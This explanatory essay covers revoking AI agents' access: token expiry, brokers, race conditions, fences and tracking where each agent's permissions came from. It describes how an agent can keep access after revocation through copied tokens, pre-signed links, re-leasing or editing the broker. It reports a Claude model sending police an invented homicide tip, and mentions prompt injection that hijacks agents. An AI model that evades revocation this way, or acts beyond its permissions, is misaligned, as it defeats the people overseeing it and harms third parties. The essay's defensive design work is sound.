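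Narrowing a copy does not change the original, so narrowing alone does not let Alice revoke access. Suppose her agent receives a token valid for 15 minutes, and she revokes it at minute 2. A payment service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the token for another 13 minutes, which allows about 78 more calls at one every ten seconds. A broker that checks on each call whether she has revoked the token will refuse the next call.

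A token with lifetime *L*, revoked at time *t* after issue, keeps working for another *L* − *t*. If Alice is equally likely to revoke it at any moment in its lifetime, the average delay is *L*/2. Shorter lifetimes reduce this delay, but the agent has to renew more often: 32 times in an eight-hour day for 15-minute tokens, and 960 times for 30-second ones. Expiring tokens are already common, and AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends temporary credentials for agents running on Amazon's cloud.

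Regular renewal can also serve as a dead man's switch. In Karp's thread, Matt Rice described a capability that lapses unless Alice sends a signal, or heartbeat, every hour. This protects her if she loses her connection and cannot send a revocation. A macaroon can work similarly if it has a caveat that requires a recent proof from another server, because Alice can tell that server to stop issuing proofs. Karp objected that a timeout is only a backup, because Alice may want to revoke before it runs out. With an hourly signal, she might have to wait almost an hour.

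Karp also pointed out that tokens don't need a caretaker. The owner can tell the service to stop honouring a particular token, which avoids sending every request through a go-between. But the service must then check a current list of revoked tokens, so it loses the convenience of checking tokens offline. If it downloads the list every minute, Alice could wait up to a minute for a revocation to take effect.

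A broker avoids most of this delay but adds a step to every call. AgentCap's checks each took less than 0.2 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the time a language model needs to choose its next action. A broker on another machine would also add a trip across the network. A more serious problem is that the broker has to stay available. If it fails, the system must either block every call, which stops the agent from working, or let calls through, which stops revocation from working. The broker is also an attractive target for attackers because it holds everyone's credentials.

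### Keys that come back in the results

A broker can refuse every call after revocation and still leave the agent with access, if an earlier call returned a credential. Cloud storage services, for example, offer pre-signed links, web addresses that let anyone who has them download a file until a set time. Here Alice uses the earlier `makeCaretaker` function to give her agent access to a storage tool:

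```javascript
const [agentStore, revoker] = makeCaretaker(cloudStore);
const link = agentStore.shareLink("accounts.xlsx", { days: 7 });
revoker.revoke();
agentStore.read("accounts.xlsx");   // Error: revoked
fetch(link);                        // still downloads the file
```

The link leads straight to the storage service, so the download bypasses the caretaker. A tool that creates a new API key also provides access that bypasses the caretaker, possibly for longer. An ordinary membrane would not help, because links and keys are text, which it lets through.

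*agent secrets*, a command-line program, leases stored credentials to an agent for a limited time. Its `secrets lease github_token` command prints the token itself by default, and `secrets revoke` ends the lease. But an agent that has copied the token can keep using it after the lease ends, until GitHub stops accepting it.

The broker can prevent this by keeping the link, giving the agent a label such as "file 1", and fetching the file whenever the agent requests it. But the broker has to detect which results contain credentials. Some keys have a recognisable format, but an unfamiliar service may return a key that looks like an ordinary string, so whoever connects the tool has to mark those fields by hand. Where that is impractical, Alice can leave out tools that create keys, or make their links expire after a minute or so.

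### Keeping the revoker away from the agent

Revocation is also useless if the agent can reverse it. A coding agent that runs under Alice's account has her ambient authority, and may be able to edit the broker's settings or open the page where she manages permissions. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) describe a system that intercepts an agent's calls and its use of web pages. The user adds or removes permissions on a dashboard that the agent cannot change without the user's consent.

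Attackers can also exploit the agent's own statements. Santos-Grueiro's system, PORTICO, closes a grant when tests pass, but only if PORTICO ran the tests. If the model writes that it has finished, PORTICO records the text but does not act on it, because otherwise a prompt injection could close a grant early or keep one open.

Letting an agent give up its own access does no harm. When *agent secrets* issues a lease in its structured format, the output includes a suggested command for ending it. But an agent that can run `secrets lease` once may be able to run it again a second after Alice ends the first lease. She therefore needs to block new leases as well as cancel the current one, and to do both from an account that the agent cannot use.

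## Does revocation stop what an agent has already set in motion?

Revoking access stops new requests, but a request that has already passed the permission check can still go ahead. For example, if a payment service has approved a payment from Alice's agent but has not yet sent the money, the payment may still go through after Alice revokes the agent's permission.

Murray's revocable membrane failed through the same race, which Redell had already described in his thesis. In Redell's version, A has given B a capability to modify an object X, and both of them reach X through a layer of software that manages it:

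1. B asks the layer to modify X.
2. The layer checks B's privilege and finds it valid.
3. A revokes the privilege.
4. A looks at X and sees its original state.
5. The layer carries out the modification it approved in step 2.
6. A looks again and finds that X has changed.

Redell's solution was to have the layer lock every part of X it is about to touch before it checks the privilege. If B's request already holds the lock, A cannot look at X in step 4 until the modification is complete. A then sees only the modified X, as if B had changed it before the revocation. The change may still happen slightly after A revokes, but no program can detect this except by measuring time. Redell added that checking privileges at the time of the call, as some systems of his day did, is not very useful when privileges can be revoked.

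Redell's lock lets A revoke at once and delays only A's next look at X, whereas the lock in Swasey and colleagues' caretaker makes the owner wait before revoking. Delaying that look is enough as long as everyone who can see X goes through the same lock. But a supplier who receives Alice's money does not go through any lock of hers, so a payment that goes through after she revokes is a real loss to her.

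### Checking at the moment of the effect

The JavaScript caretakers shown earlier avoided the race because no other code could run between the check and the call. A tool that talks to a server has to wait for replies, and this reopens the gap:

```javascript
async function pay(invoice) {
  if (revoked) throw new Error("revoked");
  const hold = await bank.reserve(invoice.amount);  // Alice revokes during this wait
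  await bank.send(hold, invoice.payee);             // the money still goes out
}
```

Each `await` pauses the function until the bank replies, and Alice's revoker can run during the pause. A second check before `send` would shorten the time between the check and the transfer, but Alice could still revoke permission while the request travels to the bank, so only the bank can check at the moment it moves the money.

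Bucci, Caballero and Karp make this a general principle in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation: "Evaluation must occur at execution, not issuance." They accept that some race between using a permission and revoking it is unavoidable, but they ask services to look up the permission's current state before acting on it, instead of assuming that an earlier answer still holds.

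Checking permissions at execution helps only if somebody has revoked them. The draft uses the term "ghost execution" for an agent that carries on with valid credentials after its job is over. If a program renews the agent's token overnight, every check the next morning will pass, even if the reason for the job no longer exists. A person or program has to tell the service that the job has ended.

### Work that has left the agent

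Agents also hand work to other machines, where it can continue after the agents have stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has put a message in a durable queue and made a reservation with a provider. The agent's controller cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees that the agent's process has exited. A worker on another machine can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

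None of those three steps reached the queue. In the Model Context Protocol and in A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, cancellation is a request that may arrive too late. Revoking a token blocks that token, but the agent may have used it to obtain another, or the provider may not check it again when completing the reservation. A process exiting shows only that one program has stopped. Work has also continued after cancellations and timeouts in real agent frameworks, according to *Stop Means Stop*, a study cited by Zhu and Wang.

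The proposed solution begins with a "cut". A central ledger marks the original grant as retired, and from then on nobody can issue, widen or pass on authority under it. At the same moment, the ledger freezes a list of the services involved and the messages in transit between them. The cut alone does not stop work that already has authority. To stop that work, each service must install a "fence", a check at the point where an effect would happen that refuses requests based on the retired grant.

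Suppose Alice revokes the grant at 10:00:00 and the payment service installs its fence at 10:00:03. A payment that the service accepts at 10:00:02 still goes ahead, and the service later issues a receipt for it. The service refuses an identical payment at 10:00:04. The fence doesn't undo payments accepted during those three seconds, but Alice can find out exactly which ones went through.

She also needs to know about messages between services. One service may report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another may report an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Both reports are accurate, yet the message can still cause a payment. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message a unique identifier and require three sets to match:

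messages sent = messages on the frozen list = messages accounted for

A message is accounted for once its recipient has accepted it, a fence has rejected it, or an enforced deadline has passed. If the recipient accepted it, the resulting work must be accounted for too. Comparing message identifiers is safer than comparing totals, because in a total, a duplicate of one message could hide the loss of another.

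A verifier then gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the retired grant can no longer cause a new effect at any of the listed services. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier has found something still live, such as an open task or an unanswered message. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. If a service never replies, the verdict is "indeterminate" however long Alice waits, because the protocol never counts silence as success.

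Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 prepared cases, and all 17 ended as expected. The most informative ones gave a worker process a task, cancelled it, and let the worker attempt the same effect after confirming the cancellation:

| What the controller did | Late effects accepted | Late effects refused |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled only | 2 | 0 |
| Cancelled and made a cut | 1 | 0 |
| Cancelled, made a cut and installed a fence | 0 | 2 |

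The fence also held in one case where the ledger restarted and one where a process was using an out-of-date copy of it. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately corrupted, even though they had recalculated the checksums to hide the changes.

The tests used no live providers, and the "effects" were entries in a local file. The results support the claim that a fence, rather than the timing of the cancellation, stops a late effect, but they don't show how the protocol would perform with a real bank or airline. The guarantee covers only services that are registered with the protocol and can enforce a fence. Alice cannot install a fence at her bank, so if the bank offers neither a fence nor a reliable way to check what is still pending, the correct verdict is "indeterminate".

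### When two grants support the same worker

Cutting off every agent below a withdrawn grant can stop stray work, but it can also cut off agents that are still needed. Suppose Alice's mail agent and bookkeeping agent both use the same invoice reader, which has a helper. If she withdraws the mail agent's right to use the reader, cutting off the reader and its helper would also disrupt the bookkeeping agent, which still needs the reader.

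Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define what should happen. Treat the agents as points and each grant as an arrow, and let reach(*G*) be all the agents that Alice's authority reaches in the graph *G*. Withdrawing a grant *e* should cut off

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

which means every agent that had authority before and has no remaining route to it afterwards. In Alice's case:

| Grants withdrawn | Who should lose authority | Who loses it if Alice cuts everything below |
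|---|---|---|
| Mail agent → reader | Nobody | Reader and helper |
| Bookkeeping agent → reader | Nobody | Reader and helper |
| Both | Reader and helper | Reader and helper |

Software that checks withdrawals one at a time and adds up the results gets the last row wrong. No single withdrawal affects any agent on its own, so the software finds no affected agents, and the reader keeps working without a valid grant. Liu and colleagues found that, in randomly generated graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 sampled sets of withdrawals.

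Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid grant, VERA's rule always kept the agent and cutting everything below the withdrawn grant always removed it, as follows from the definitions. How often agents are shared is more useful to know. At least one agent was shared in 13 of the 25 combinations, although they designed the workflows themselves. In 28 applications by other developers, 31 of 47 workflow graphs had a step that could be reached from more than one other step. Passing work along is not quite the same as granting authority, but sharing looks common enough to matter.

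Revocation can also remove too little when a chain of agents crosses organisations. If a company revokes only the agents in its own records, a helper agent at another company keeps working. This happened in all 880 of the LangGraph revocations that should have affected an agent elsewhere.

VERA treats either grant as sufficient, so a payment that needs two approvals would require a different rule. It also relies on other software to deliver revocations, so a service using a stored copy of the permissions may let some calls through before a revocation reaches it, as with the downloaded lists of revoked tokens described earlier.

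Redell's family tree of capabilities avoids some of this problem, because a program that receives access from two sources holds two capabilities and can lose one without the other. Agent frameworks more often attach authority to the agent as a whole. The invoice reader may then continue a job for the mail agent by relying on the bookkeeping agent's grant. Zhu and Wang allow this only if the reader switches openly to the other grant, which must cover exactly the work that remains. If the job needed both grants from the start, the job must stop.

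### What the system has to remember

Applying any of these rules requires a record of where each agent's authority came from. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export, after which its organisation revokes the grant to the agent's manager. If the agent's authority came only through the manager, the export must not run. If the organisation had also authorised the agent directly, the export may go ahead. Before the revocation, a list of who can do what is the same in both cases.

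Choi and colleagues calculate how much information a system has to store to keep track of permissions. With *N* agents, one kind of permission and no revocation, it needs about *N* bits, one per agent to record whether that agent has access. With revocation it may need about *N*², because each agent could have received a grant from the organisation or from any of the other agents. For 100 agents, that is 10,000 bits instead of 100, which is still little more than a kilobyte and easy for an ordinary database to store.

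Language models did much worse at keeping the record themselves. Choi and colleagues wrote pairs of histories that ended with the same revocation and the same question but had opposite correct answers, and counted a pair only if the model got both right. Two models, Qwen and Gemma, read events in batches and updated a memory of up to 1,024 tokens (roughly, word fragments). Using these memories, Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma answered 61. Given an exact record of the grants instead, they answered 94 and 88. The exact record always fitted within the same token limit, so the models had enough room to keep it.

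Results were even worse with short summaries. GPT-5.6 answered 30 of 32 pairs correctly from the full history and none from a 256-token summary. The two summaries in each pair were identical, so nobody could have answered both correctly. The result shows the risk of compressing an agent's history without keeping the grants, but little about the model's reasoning.

In a further test, Qwen made eight unauthorised attempts in each of two runs of 128 episodes. All eight went through in the run where the permission check was only advisory, and none did in the run where a gate outside the model enforced it. The model's judgement was no better with the gate in place, which is a good reason to keep both the record and the decision outside the model.

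Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, point out that restoring an agent from a backup could also restore permissions that its owner has since withdrawn. They would give the restored copy a new identity and require a new authorisation, even if its code is identical. A copy that was offline during the revocation may still hold an old grant, so services must check that grant against the current record when the copy comes back online.

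### Effects that remain

Even revocation that blocks every later action cannot undo one the agent has already taken. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on things its Claude models had done on real websites. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), one incident took place on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing while making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages.

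Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

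Turning off internet access can prevent another false tip, but it could not withdraw the one from July. Faster revocation would not have helped, because for two months nobody knew there was anything to revoke. The spam filter did more to limit the harm than revocation did. A rule against submitting forms, enforced outside the model, could have prevented it.

Some effects are easier to reverse. Alice can ask for a refund or cancel a booking, but Zhu and Wang treat this kind of compensation as a separate task that needs its own authorisation. If she has revoked all of the agent's access to a travel site, the agent can no longer cancel the flight it booked there.

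### The cost of stopping halfway

If Alice revokes the agent's access after it has booked a non-refundable flight but before it reserves the hotel, she is left with a flight but no hotel. An agent interrupted while moving records between two databases could leave some records in both, or could have deleted the originals before it finished copying them. Santos-Grueiro's coding agents also completed fewer tasks when their permissions expired too early, although the only harm in that case was unfinished code.

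Developers have given this problem too little attention. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews research published up to August 2026 and finds that the evidence that agents can act in more places is stronger than the evidence that they can recover safely when something goes wrong.

Bucci and colleagues recommend refusing any action that a service cannot confirm is authorised. They make an exception where refusing would do more harm than continuing, as in emergency access or safety-critical systems, but want designers to choose and justify such exceptions in advance. For the travel agent, a designer could treat booking the flight and hotel as one unit. After a revocation, the agent could finish a unit it had begun but could not start another.

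Whether Alice should allow this depends on why she is revoking. If she has changed her mind about using the agent, letting it finish the booking is probably easier than undoing a half-finished one. She could also withdraw its right to make bookings but leave it the right to cancel them, since Redell's design lets an owner remove one privilege at a time. If she suspects that somebody has hijacked the agent through a prompt injection, she should stop it at once, because an attacker could use even the right to cancel against her. She or another program would then have to clean up, starting from the services' receipts for what the agent had done.
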